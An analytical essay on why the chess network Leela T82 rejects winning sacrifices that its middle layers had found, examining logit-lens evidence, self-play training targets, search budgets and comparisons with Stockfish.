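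Sandmann and colleagues call these rates lower bounds on how often the intermediate solution needs look-ahead, because information about the follow-up can also reach the first move's destination through other heads, such as L12H17, or through a third square. The correct move can therefore keep its lead after the cuts and still depend on look-ahead. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how far the true rate lies above the bound. In more than half of the eligible puzzles, the move keeps its lead with both weights cut. Some of these leads may depend on other routes, and some on a learned preference for captures and checks. A fuller test would block all information leaving the follow-up square and count the leads that remain.

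The last row also covers fewer than half of the 8,648 puzzles (3,781). In the rest, the correct move has either lost its lead by the end of layer 13 or not yet regained it. The cuts therefore link the correct move's lead to look-ahead in about 1,200 puzzles, and some of those would have flipped under unrelated damage too.

### The correct move could come up by chance

A failed puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct move leads after any one of the 14 layers before the last. Suppose each layer picked its top move at random from five plausible forcing moves, one of which is correct. With 14 independent picks, the correct move would lead at least once in 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or 96 per cent, of the puzzles. Neighbouring layers usually agree, so the real number of independent picks is much smaller. Two picks would give 36 per cent and three would give 49 per cent. The observed share, two-fifths of the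 puzzles that T82 fails, lies between these figures, so the number of forgotten puzzles is not by itself evidence that the network had found their solutions.

The early layers' preferences make them more likely to pick the correct move by luck. In 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and the early and middle layers tend to favour captures and checks anyway. In the paper's opening example, Black's queen captures on f1 with check and forces mate. This move already ranks first after layer 0, with 46 per cent of the probability, when the network can hardly have calculated anything. Two other queen captures, both of which lose, share another 39 per cent.

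The later layers of the same puzzle are harder to explain by luck. After layer 11, the winning capture has a probability of 60 per cent and the losing one on h2 still has 23. After layer 12, they have 88 and 3 per cent. The network already favoured queen captures, but only now does it clearly separate the winning one from the losing ones. The winning move then falls to 31 per cent after layer 13 and 6 per cent in the final output, where a queen retreat becomes the top move. This is a single puzzle, but the change comes in the layer that contains L12H12, as one would expect if look-ahead caused it.

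Sandmann and colleagues answer the chance objection mainly with evidence about timing. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still in first place immediately before the feed-forward stage of the last layer. In the model with 14 random picks, it would lead at any particular point in only about 21 per cent of them, so early accidents can't account for most of the set. But the lead isn't always stable. The correct move is in first place after layer 13 in only 43.7 per cent of the puzzles, so in at least 19 per cent the last attention stage must put it there just before the feed-forward stage displaces it.

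The timing doesn't exclude a more ordinary kind of chance. The reading after layer 13 plays decent but imperfect chess, and two imperfect players of different strength will each solve some puzzles that the other fails. The reading gets the first move right in 76.7 per cent of the 23,601 solved puzzles, so the last layer corrects about 5,500 and spoils the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move was leading. The true balance is probably better, because the solved set leaves out puzzles where T82 found the correct move with a probability below 50 per cent. The last layer also raises playing strength by about 600 Elo.

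Any revision this large will make some correct answers wrong, even without a bias. Showing a bias would require evidence that the last layer removes a certain type of winning move more often than expected from its overall error rate.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked four other Leela networks, with 10 or 15 layers and between 256 and 768 numbers per square. All of them have forgotten puzzles, so the phenomenon is not specific to T82's training run. But random fluctuations between layers would also produce forgotten puzzles in every network, so this result does little to rule out chance. The networks also share the same general design, with normalisation after every addition, and the look-ahead tests cover only T82.

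### An intermediate reading may not be a decision

Layer 11 receives 64 lists of numbers from layer 10, not a list of moves and probabilities. Those numbers serve many purposes, and T82 computes move probabilities only once, at the end. A move that ranks first in a reading of a middle layer may therefore never have been the network's choice.

This concern is greatest just before the last layer's feed-forward stage, which produces far larger outputs than those of earlier layers. Every intermediate reading therefore leaves out one of the biggest steps in the computation. If that step normally adjusts for how rarely sacrifices work, the readings before it will rate them too highly. The late fall would then be a justified correction, as in the invented example where a move dropped from 95 to 27 per cent.

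A smaller complication is that the policy head calculates a move's score by multiplying numbers for the origin square by numbers for the destination square. Suppose that one such pair is 2 and 3 in an intermediate layer, and that later layers add 1 to each. The pair's contribution to the score rises from 2 × 3 = 6 to 3 × 4 = 12. The change at the origin alone would have added 3 and the change at the destination alone 2, and the remaining 1 comes from the two changes together. The effect of the later layers therefore depends on the intermediate values, so the final score is not simply the intermediate reading plus an independent contribution from the later layers.

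In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the plain lens decodes the middle layers of language models correctly only about 5 to 8 per cent of the time. A learned linear translation raises this to between 30 and 36 per cent, so much of the information was there in a format the plain lens couldn't decode. T82's middle layers are clearly more readable than that, since they play at about 1,000 Elo. Still, the plateau between layers 5 and 11 may partly reflect a format the lens decodes badly, in which case these layers contain more information about the position than their ratings suggest.

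*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found cases where a translation doesn't help either. Adding a direction to the activations of a Llama language model made it name the right capital city 88 per cent of the time, but the plain lens and a tuned lens each detected the answer in fewer than 6 per cent of cases. If chess networks behave similarly, T82's activations may contain solutions that the lens misses for some of the puzzles it never appears to solve at any layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that information either lens can decode may also play no part in the prediction. It adds that the tuned lens tends to skip over intermediate computation even more than the plain one, which supports Sandmann and colleagues' decision not to use it.

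The best evidence that the readings are more than an artefact comes from the cuts in L12H12 and L13H3. They show that the lead after layer 13 depends specifically on two weights that carry information from the follow-up square. There would be no reason for this dependence if the lead had nothing to do with how T82 evaluates the move. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, cutting the weight in L12H12 also lowers the winning move's probability in the network's actual output, from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

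In this puzzle, T82 does use the solution it computes, since the winning move would have had an even lower probability without the information from the follow-up square. That result calls for a correction to Sandmann and colleagues' statement that the model computes the solution "but does not use it". The look-ahead still counts in favour of the winning move, but something else outweighs it.

A more independent check on the lens would be to freeze T82 and train a new policy head on the output of layer 13 for ordinary self-play positions, with the search's choices as targets. This head could adapt to that layer's format without learning to imitate the final output. If it also preferred the forgotten solutions, and did so more often than its general playing strength would predict, the objection that the lens result is an artefact would be much weaker.

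It would still be unclear whether T82 has calculated that the sacrifice works or has only detected a promising follow-up, because the patching, probes and cuts all concern the square where the solver's next move lands. A failed sacrifice can also have a promising follow-up, and the late layers are right to reject such a sacrifice. In one of the solved puzzles, a queen check that loses the queen for nothing is the top move after layers 9 and 10, with probabilities of 49 and 47 per cent, but the final policy gives it 0.3 per cent.

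## How a preference gets from search into the network

T82's training does not penalise sacrifices. The policy's loss only measures how far its probabilities are from the search's visit shares. If T82 has a general preference for safe moves, it must therefore come either from those shares or from how the network generalises from them. The self-play search may miss winning sacrifices, in which case the network copies its mistakes. Or the search may find them, but they are so rare in the training games that the network learns a rule fitted to the other positions.

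### How a rule for common positions reaches rare ones

A network can't store a separate answer for every chess position. Each training position changes the same parameters, so a change that helps in one position also affects the others. A simplified policy shows what follows. Suppose it adds a single learned number b to the score of every move that gives up material. For one training position, the slope of the loss with respect to b is

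∂L/∂b = P(sacrifices) − Π(sacrifices)

where P is the total probability that the policy gives to such moves and Π is their share of the search's visits. Training lowers b if the policy gives these moves too much probability and raises it if the policy gives them too little. It settles where P and Π are equal on average over the training positions. This is the sense in which Sandmann and colleagues call such priors "right in expectation".

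Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training position in 10,000 contains a winning sacrifice. The search gives the sacrifice 93 per cent of the visits and the policy gives it 16 per cent, so this position exerts an upward push of 0.77 on b. In each of the other 9,999 positions, the policy gives losing sacrifices 0.0077 percentage points too much probability, which adds up to a downward push of 0.77. The pushes cancel, so training leaves b unchanged even though the policy is badly wrong in one position and almost exactly right in the other 9,999.

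T82 has millions of parameters instead of one, so it can learn exceptions to a general tendency. It finds many sacrifices, so it has evidently learned some. But it needs enough similar examples to learn an exception, and it follows the general tendency where no exception applies. If a type of position never occurs in training, nothing corrects the tendency there.

Self-play also makes some positions rarer. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives a chess example in which the network wrongly evaluates a position as favouring White. An ordinary search chooses another move, so the position never appears in the game and the network cannot learn from it. The paper proposes a search that steers games towards such positions.

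### Leela's training search on forgotten puzzles

To test whether the training objective caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on all 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using the settings from the run that produced T82's training data. To encourage exploration, the search flattens the policy's probabilities and adds noise to them at the root. It also treats every unvisited root move as a certain win, so it tries each legal move at least once. It stops when further visits barely change the distribution, which took a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles.

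If the puzzle had come up in training, the resulting visit shares would have been the policy's target. The cross-entropy in the table is the policy's training loss against these shares, so lower is better.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Visits on the solution, mean | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Solution is the most visited move | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Cross-entropy of the reading after layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
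| Cross-entropy of the final output | 2.223 | 0.523 |
| Reading after layer 13 is closer to the search | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The search nearly always finds the sacrifices that the policy rejects. This fits the earlier finding that T82's value head recognises most of these wins once the first move has been played, so a single visit to the solution is often enough to show that it is promising. If the forgotten puzzles had been training positions, the loss would have pushed the policy strongly towards the solutions. Sandmann and colleagues think that these puzzles most likely never occurred in training and that T82 applies to them a preference that works well elsewhere.

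The value head also underrates these positions before the solution has been played. Neither head predicts what the search will find, as one would expect if such positions were very rare in the training games.

T82's last layer lowers the loss by an average of 0.23 per puzzle across the forgotten and solved sets together, so training on these 32,249 puzzles alone would still keep it. The layer raises the loss by about 0.51 on the average forgotten puzzle and lowers it by about 0.50 on the average solved one. The reading after layer 13 is closer to the search than the final output is in 77.5 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3 per cent of the solved ones.

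The puzzle selection exaggerates this contrast, because the final output is wrong in every forgotten puzzle and right in every solved one. Any last step that changes the probabilities a lot would look harmful on the forgotten puzzles and helpful on the solved ones, even if it had no bias against sacrifices. The two percentages therefore can't establish such a bias. The 93.1 per cent doesn't depend on comparing layers, and is good evidence that the training objective doesn't favour the policy's mistakes.

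It may still be somewhat too high for missed sacrifices in general. The selection kept only puzzles in which T82 found the rest of the solution after the sacrifice, which makes the search's task easier. The search also used the finished T82, while the networks that guided the original self-play games may have been worse at recognising the wins. And in 49 forgotten puzzles, the search favours another move, although Stockfish confirms that the solution wins. In most of these, the value head evaluates the sacrifice as losing, so the search soon stops visiting it. Training on these positions would teach the policy to avoid a winning move.

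### When search passes on the policy's preferences

The search also starts from the policy's own probabilities, so a preference can influence the target that is meant to correct it. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the policy that maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds that this policy gives every move the same selection score. If u is that common score, the selection formula from the first section gives each move's share of N visits as roughly

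N(a)/N ≈ (c / √N) · P(a) / (u − Q(a))

In a position with only two moves, a sacrifice might have a prior of 2 per cent and a quiet move 98 per cent. With c = 1.5 and 800 visits, the sacrifice gets about 91 per cent of the visits if its average value is 0.6 higher, so one search is enough to overcome the prior. If its value is only 0.05 higher, it gets about 12 per cent. A policy trained on those visit shares would raise the sacrifice's prior to 12 per cent, and the next search would then give it about a third of the visits. The preference for the quiet move still disappears eventually, but only if similar positions keep coming up and the value estimates are right.

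The advantage of a real sacrifice is often modest, so the search would correct a bias against real sacrifices much more slowly than a bias against forced wins. Real sacrifices rarely make good puzzles, so the forgotten puzzles provide little evidence about them. Short searches make the problem worse because, as Braun points out, a short search that mostly repeats the network's first preference produces many training positions but little new information about the policy.

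In other games, search may give the network poor training targets even when a forced win exists. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of perfect solvers. (In Chomp, players take turns removing squares from a grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses.) The agents chose an optimal move 78.5 per cent of the time in Connect Four and 47.4 per cent of the time on a 10×11 Chomp board. In 14.4 per cent of the lost Connect Four positions, the player to move went on to win because the opponent made a mistake, so the value head learned from the wrong result for that position.

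Kong and colleagues also trained agents with an additional loss term that rewarded the solver's moves. On the 10×11 Chomp board, these agents played perfectly in all 60 test games from the normal starting position, but they found an optimal move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. Though 35 positions are a small sample, the result suggests that a network can make mistakes in unfamiliar positions even when it learns from a perfect solver.

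### A tactical rule added to search and taken away

In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a tactical rule to the search and later removed it to measure what the network had absorbed. They used Gomoku, in which five stones in a row wins, on a 9×9 board and Go on a 19×19 board. A small program looked for urgent moves, such as blocking a row of four in Gomoku or rescuing stones that the opponent could capture next move in Go.

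The rule had a soft version, which raised the priors of urgent moves at the root of the search, and a hard version, which removed all other moves whenever there was a forced one. Neither changed the network's input or loss, so the rule could affect what the network learned only through the search's visits and the positions that the guided games reached.

Li and colleagues switched such a rule on and off separately in training and in testing, whereas most studies would train one agent with the rule and another without it, then compare the two complete agents. The table shows how often each agent made a correct defensive move after 40 rounds of training.

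| Rule in training | Rule in testing | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| soft | none | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| hard | none | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| none | hard | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| hard | hard | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The first three rows show that the networks learned something from the rule, because they were tested without it. They learned about as much from the soft version as from the hard one, so removing the alternatives isn't necessary. But comparing only the complete agents, in the first and last rows, would greatly exaggerate how much the networks learned. In Gomoku, that comparison gives a gain of 86 points, but only about 13 remain without the rule.

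Testing without the rule still included an ordinary search of 32 simulations, so these results reflect both the policy and the search. In Go, the probability the policy gave to correct tactical moves rose from 0.3 to 24.0 per cent with the hard rule. In Gomoku, it rose only from 2.5 to 3.4 per cent, but the search turned this change into a much larger difference in the moves played.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned the rule in general. In one of the Gomoku runs, they compared familiar defensive shapes with shapes absent from training, such as rows of four with a gap. On the familiar shapes, the network trained with the hard rule defended correctly in 47 of 271 positions and the one trained without it in none, a difference of 17.3 percentage points. On the new shapes, they defended correctly in 67 and 48 of 1,500 positions, a difference of 1.3 points. Most of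 the new positions could be defended, since every agent solved 1,461 of them with the hard rule switched on.

The search followed one general rule, but the network apparently learned a collection of familiar shapes, which Li and colleagues describe as "motif-level rather than rule-level". T82's apparent preference for safe moves may likewise consist of many local habits, such as not leaving a rook where a pawn can take it. In ordinary positions, such habits would be hard to tell apart from a general rule against losing material.

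The result also raises a difficulty for Sandmann and colleagues' explanation, which requires a preference that carries over to unusual positions. The preference that Li and colleagues taught hardly carried over. The two findings are compatible if networks learn exceptions more narrowly than defaults. A Gomoku defence requires the network to recognise a particular shape and pick out one square. Avoiding the loss of a rook requires much less, and nearly every game provides examples. In an unfamiliar position, T82 might fail to recognise why a sacrifice works but still recognise that it loses a rook. Neither study tested this idea.

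The Gomoku and Go results may not hold for Leela. The agents were very weak. The Go networks trained on only about 1,280 games per run, and without the rule they almost never found the correct defence. A stronger network might generalise better. Each condition had three training runs, too few to estimate the variation between them reliably, and the test on new shapes used just one. Also, a programmer wrote the rule and imposed it from the first game, whereas a preference about material develops gradually from the engine's own results and has many exceptions.

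The experiment also can't show how the rule reached the network. The rule changed the search's visits in each position and, because good defence makes games longer, also changed which positions came up. Li and colleagues propose separating these effects by collecting positions from guided and unguided games and searching each set both with and without the rule. Training a network on each of the four combinations would show which effect matters more. The same design would work for material in chess, with a search that slightly favours or penalises sacrifices in place of the tactical rule.

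### Fine-tuning for play without search

A policy that learns to match visit shares is not directly trained to play well on its own. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained BT4, the larger Leela network, further on games it played against itself without search. The policy chose its moves at random according to its probabilities. Training made a move more likely if the value head rated the position after it higher than the position before it, and less likely if the rating fell. In their main version, a penalty also kept the policy from dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising.

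After 2,000 updates, this raised accuracy on 100,000 puzzles by about one percentage point, to 94.87 per cent, without making the network weaker. The network solved 1,405 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 383 it had previously solved. Accuracy on checkmates in four moves rose from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent.

The original network had chosen a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. Whether each mistake disappeared depended on how much probability that network had given to the solution.

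| Original probability of the solution | Positions | Corrected by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 390 | none |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

In 71 per cent of the positions the network got wrong, the solution had been its second choice. Where fine-tuning corrected the mistake, the original top move had typically led by only 6.5 percentage points, compared with 24 points where the mistake remained. The training method helps to explain this, because it can reinforce a move only after trying it, and a move with a probability of 2 per cent comes up about once in fifty attempts. A strong preference against a move that works can therefore persist, because training rarely tries the move.

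Miłosz and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning restores winning moves that the last layers had pushed down. The results are compatible with this, but any general improvement in the policy would also correct the closest mistakes first. Testing the idea would require reading BT4's intermediate layers before and after fine-tuning and checking whether the winning moves it recovers are sacrifices more often than those it still misses. In T82's forgotten puzzles, the solution's median probability is 16 per cent. If fine-tuning corrected mistakes there at the same rates as in BT4, most would remain.

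Training on puzzle solutions alone raised accuracy further but weakened the network by about 260 Elo. It won 169 of 1,000 games against the original and lost 730. If Miłosz and colleagues are right to blame the choice of training positions for forgotten puzzles, the same mechanism could explain this loss of strength, working in the opposite direction. Every puzzle contains a winning tactic, so a network trained only on puzzles could learn to expect one everywhere. The analysis covered only the weaker network's results, so it doesn't show whether that network played more unsound sacrifices.

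In a less extreme case, one version replaced the penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many moves. It solved slightly more puzzles than the main version, at 94.90 per cent, but played no better than the original network. A change that makes a policy find more sacrifices may therefore fail to improve its play, or may weaken it.

### An error, or a good rule with costly exceptions

T82 is wrong by its own training objective in nearly all the forgotten puzzles, since the search would have put most of its visits on the solution. If these mistakes come from a preference for keeping material, the preference may still be useful. It could lower the average loss in ordinary games by more than it raises the loss in a few unusual positions, and no network of limited size will learn every exception.

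The evidence so far is consistent with a good rule that leads to serious mistakes in some exceptional positions, and it suggests that the network could have learned some of those exceptions. The last layer improves T82's play overall, and BT4 became much weaker when trained only on exceptional positions. But fine-tuning through self-play corrected over a thousand of BT4's puzzle mistakes without making it weaker, so at least some of those mistakes were not necessary for good play elsewhere.

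None of this measures the value of the preference itself, because the last layer affects much more than the choice between safe moves and sacrifices, and training on puzzles changes more than how a network treats sacrifices. A more direct test would weaken the preference by small amounts in ordinary self-play positions and calculate the policy's loss against the search each time. If the loss rose with every reduction, the preference would be about as strong as the training objective warrants; if it fell at first, the preference would be too strong. Researchers could try to weaken the preference by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the network's activations to push its behaviour one way.

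Another approach is to change the positions from which self-play games start. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a version of AlphaZero that started half of its games from hard puzzle positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports a similar experiment with the Go engine KataGo, in which about 70 per cent of the games started from a single famous problem or its variations. Most of these games started from the variations, partly because the developers were unsure whether the engine could learn the problem at all. Modern Go engines judge large fights poorly and have blind spots for unusual shapes.

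For chess, the starting positions would have to include sacrifices that fail as well as ones that work, or the network might learn to sacrifice more often. Researchers would also need to keep some types of sacrifice out of training. If the network improved only on the types it had practised, it would have learned new exceptions while the old preference remained. If it also found more of the winning sacrifices among the types it had not practised, without playing more of the losing ones or getting worse at ordinary games, the original preference was too strong.

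## What search corrects and what it misses

Leela normally searches before it moves, so a policy that underrates a sacrifice can lose the engine a game only if the search misses the sacrifice too. A low prior delays the search's first visit to the sacrifice. After that, how soon the search visits it again depends mostly on the value head.

### How a low prior delays a sacrifice

In Leela's default settings, the constant c in the selection formula starts at 1.745. Suppose the policy's favourite move has a prior of 0.60 and an average value of 0.10, while a winning sacrifice has a prior of 0.02. The sacrifice has no visits yet, so the search uses a placeholder of −0.20 as its value. If all n visits so far went to the favourite, the two scores are

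favourite: 0.10 + 1.745 · 0.60 · √n / (1 + n)

sacrifice: −0.20 + 1.745 · 0.02 · √n

After 50 visits, the favourite still has the higher score, 0.25 to the sacrifice's 0.05. The sacrifice overtakes it after about 127 visits, when both scores are close to 0.19. The sacrifice would get its first visit after about 12 visits if its prior were 0.10, and after about 407 if its prior were 0.01.

Leela softens this effect by flattening the priors before the search uses them. Sandmann and colleagues list the default *temperature* as 1.359, which means that the engine divides the policy's scores by that number. A move that the policy rates as 30 times more probable than another is then only about 12 times more probable. (The priors in the example are the flattened ones.)

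A delay of 127 visits hardly matters if the sacrifice is the engine's next move. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) gives Leela's average speed in a 2021 tournament final as about 140,000 positions per second, so the search would try the sacrifice within a millisecond. The delay matters much more if the sacrifice comes later in a line, because the position where it is possible must itself receive the 127 visits. If four moves lead to that position and each gets a tenth of the visits to the position before it, the whole search needs about 1.3 million visits.

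### What the value head has to recognise

After the search's first visit to the sacrifice, the value head's estimate replaces the placeholder. If the estimate is 0.60, the sacrifice's score rises to about 0.80, far above the favourite's, and the next visits all go to the sacrifice. If the estimate is −0.50, the score falls to about −0.30. With c held constant, the second visit comes only after about 1,300 visits in total. If that visit also returns −0.50, the third comes after about 2,800. A wrong evaluation can therefore delay a sacrifice much longer than a low prior does. The delay also keeps the search from looking deeper into the sacrifice, since each visit normally adds only one new position to the tree.

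In the forgotten puzzles, the first evaluation after the solution is usually good. The value head's estimated chance of winning rises on average from 21.6 per cent before the solution to 75.6 per cent after it, compared with 63.0 to 88.6 per cent in the solved puzzles.

The low estimate before the move doesn't contradict the high one after it. The *Bellman equation*, a standard relation in reinforcement learning, connects the value of a position s to the values of the positions that its moves lead to:

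V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

Here π(m) is the probability that the player chooses move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. A winning move raises the value of the position only in proportion to how likely the player is to play it. Sandmann and colleagues used T82's policy for π and sorted the moves by Stockfish's evaluation. The table shows where the chance of winning comes from in the forgotten puzzles.

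| Moves | Policy's probability | Chance of winning after the move | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8 points |
| Other winning moves | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3 points |
| Slightly better for the player | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1 points |
| About level | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3 points |
| Slightly worse for the player | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6 points |
| Losing | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9 points |
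| Total | 100% | | 23.0% |

The sum of 23.0 per cent is close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6. If the policy gave the solution 90 per cent instead of 16.9, that move alone would contribute 68 points. In the solved puzzles, the policy still puts some probability on losing moves, so the sum gives a 16.0 per cent chance of losing, close to the value head's 15.4. The match is less close for draws, where the direct estimate is 6 to 8 points higher than the sum.

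The agreement holds only when the policy plays alone. If π is set to the visit shares from the self-play search, the chance of winning would be at least about 70 per cent, so the value head's estimate before the move is much too low for the full engine. The search can still succeed because it compares the positions after each move, where the estimates are better.

### Solve rates by search budget

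Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela on both sets of puzzles with its default settings and search limits from 1 to 2,048 nodes (positions in the search tree). They counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the correct first move. They then repeated the test with an engine that took its priors from the logit-lens reading after layer 13 but kept the normal value head.

| Puzzles | Priors from | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
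|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | final output | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | final output | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With one node, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the 0 and 100 per cent follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles. Eight nodes are enough to correct more than half of the mistakes, and at 2,048 nodes fewer than one in a hundred remain. Because the final layer's priors are lower, the engine needs 32 nodes with them to do slightly better than it does with 8 nodes and the earlier priors.

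This comparison favours layer 13, since the forgotten set contains only puzzles that the final output gets wrong. In the standard collection of 10,000 puzzles, about 450 are forgotten and 8,860 are solved. If the rates in the table held for that mix, the two engines would differ by less than 0.3 percentage points at every budget from 8 nodes up. A very short search would then almost eliminate both the last layer's large advantage on puzzles and the harm from the sacrifices it gets wrong. Testing whether the same is true of ordinary positions would require games between the two engines.

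The normal engine did not solve 71 of the forgotten puzzles at any of these budgets, and the engine with the earlier priors did not solve 38. Better priors therefore help with some of the hardest puzzles, but not all of them.

### Failures that long searches didn't correct

Maharaj and colleagues tested a much harder sacrifice, in a position known as Plaskett's puzzle. Gijs van Breukelen composed the puzzle in 1970, and it became famous in 1987 when the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it at a tournament and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White starts with two knight checks and then, already far behind in material, gives a bishop check that lets Black's king take the knight. In the corrected version, White forces checkmate in 15 moves.

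Leela searched 60 million nodes without finding the checkmate. Its policy assigned a probability of 7.4 per cent to the correct first move and 15.8 per cent to a knight capture, and 92.5 per cent of the search went into the capture. When the search ended, Leela still put White's chance of winning after the correct move at only 4.9 per cent. Maharaj and colleagues explain that the engine has to find the whole checkmate before it rates the sacrifice as worthwhile. This is consistent with p.b.'s finding on composed problems that the value head gave White no chance once White was far enough behind in material.

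When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the checkmate after 5.5 million nodes. The original search had used 7.4 per cent of its 60 million nodes, or about 4.4 million, on that move. At the same rate, it would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million nodes in total, so it may have stopped not far short of the solution. The prior of the first move explains part of the delay, but most of the difficulty is that Leela needs millions of nodes to find the checkmate even after that move.

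*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) reports another failure, in a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White can force checkmate in five moves, starting with a rook move that gives no check. The policy gave this move a prior of 16.5 per cent, second to a rook check at 35.9 per cent. The search did not find the checkmate after more than a million nodes. The prior was high enough for an early visit, but the value head gave White almost the same chance of winning after either move (63.5 and 64.5 per cent), which did little to direct the search towards the right one. A bias towards safe moves is an unlikely cause, because the network preferred the rook check, which is the more forcing move.

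The search quickly corrected the policy in their other examples. In one, a queen sacrifice leads to checkmate on the next move. The policy gave the sacrifice only 16 per cent, against 61 per cent for a knight move, but the value head already gave White a 79 per cent chance of winning after it. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 nodes and found the checkmate after 15. In a pawn endgame built to imitate the counting game Nim, the policy gave 50 per cent to a losing pawn move and 21 per cent to the winning one. The value head rated the winning move clearly higher, and the search corrected the mistake within a few nodes.

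Zhou and Riis distinguish "champion" play, which wins from the normal starting position, from "expert" play, which finds the best move in every legal position. Self-play trains an engine to be a champion. It can win nearly all its games and still misjudge positions it rarely reaches, such as those common in composed puzzles.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues observed this in noughts and crosses, where they could check every position (*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, 2023). Their AlphaZero agent played perfectly with search, yet its value network confidently predicted a loss in some winning positions. The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions the policy chose the winning move even though the value estimate was wrong, the reverse of T82's forgotten puzzles. Search can hide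 either fault, so strong results don't guarantee that both parts of the network are reliable.

The two chess tests are now mainly of historical interest because they used convolutional networks, which Leela has since replaced with transformers. Sandmann and colleagues tested T82 with version 0.33 of the engine, which also played in the 2025 championship final. Their results were far better, but their puzzles were easier, so the results don't show that the old weaknesses have gone. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those take only two moves. Searching another 60 million nodes on Plaskett's puzzle with a current network would take about seven minutes at the 2021 tournament speed.

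### How Stockfish misses sacrifices

Stockfish uses *alpha-beta search*, which gives each move the value of the position reached if both sides play their best moves. If one move guarantees the player +0.3 and another allows a reply that leaves the player at −1.0, the second move is already worse. The search can drop it without examining the opponent's other replies, which saves time without changing the result.

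Stockfish also uses riskier shortcuts. It searches repeatedly, each time to a greater depth. At each depth, it orders the moves by how promising they look and examines the later ones less deeply, a technique called *late move reductions*. Maharaj and colleagues think Stockfish probably put the bishop check in Plaskett's puzzle near the end of the order, because other moves leave White with more material. So Stockfish can be slow to consider sacrifices too, though in its case the cause is search rules that programmers wrote.

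These delays shrink as the search gets deeper. Stockfish 14 solved the corrected puzzle in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, after searching about 1.9 billion positions. The checkmate is 30 plies away, and the engine had to reach a nominal depth of 37 to find it. Leela, by contrast, keeps giving a line that looks bad only a small share of the visits, however long the search runs, until an evaluation somewhere in that line improves.

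The engines also differ in how they treat a good line once they find it. Suppose that 19 visits to a sacrifice return −0.5 and the twentieth reaches a position worth +0.9. Leela's average is then still −0.43 and needs more visits to rise. An alpha-beta search adopts the +0.9 at once if the opponent has no better defence. This helps with sacrifices that have a single winning line, but one evaluation that is far too high can also lead the search to a wrong move.

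Stockfish can examine many bad lines because its evaluation network is so small. Maharaj and colleagues put its tournament speed at about 150 million positions per second, roughly a thousand times Leela's. Given the first move of the puzzle, Stockfish needed to search about 500 million positions and Leela only 5.5 million. Leela searched far more selectively, but at tournament speeds it would have taken about 39 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds for Stockfish.

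Learned and calculating engines differ less than they used to. Stockfish 14's network learned to predict the results of Stockfish's own searches. The notes on Stockfish 18 describe training on over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, and those on Stockfish 19 add that a strong Leela network rescored all of the training positions. Stockfish's evaluation may therefore share some of the misjudgements of Leela's value head. But because Stockfish has no policy network, it can't inherit a low prior for sacrifices.

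Stockfish is currently stronger than Leela in the main computer championship, the Top Chess Engine Championship. It beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the Season 28 final in 2025, a margin of about 50 Elo, according to the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela missed the final in Season 29, which ended in April 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* lists it third in the qualifying division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and a newer engine, Reckless, with 34. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59 to 41 in the final.

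A user of the chess forum TalkChess pointed out that Leela still scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in that season's qualifying division, but Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, replied that the division has too few games for the result to count. None of these scores can be attributed specifically to how the engines handle sacrifices. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors, so the scores also depend partly on how much of each the organisers provide.

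### How much of the strength is learned

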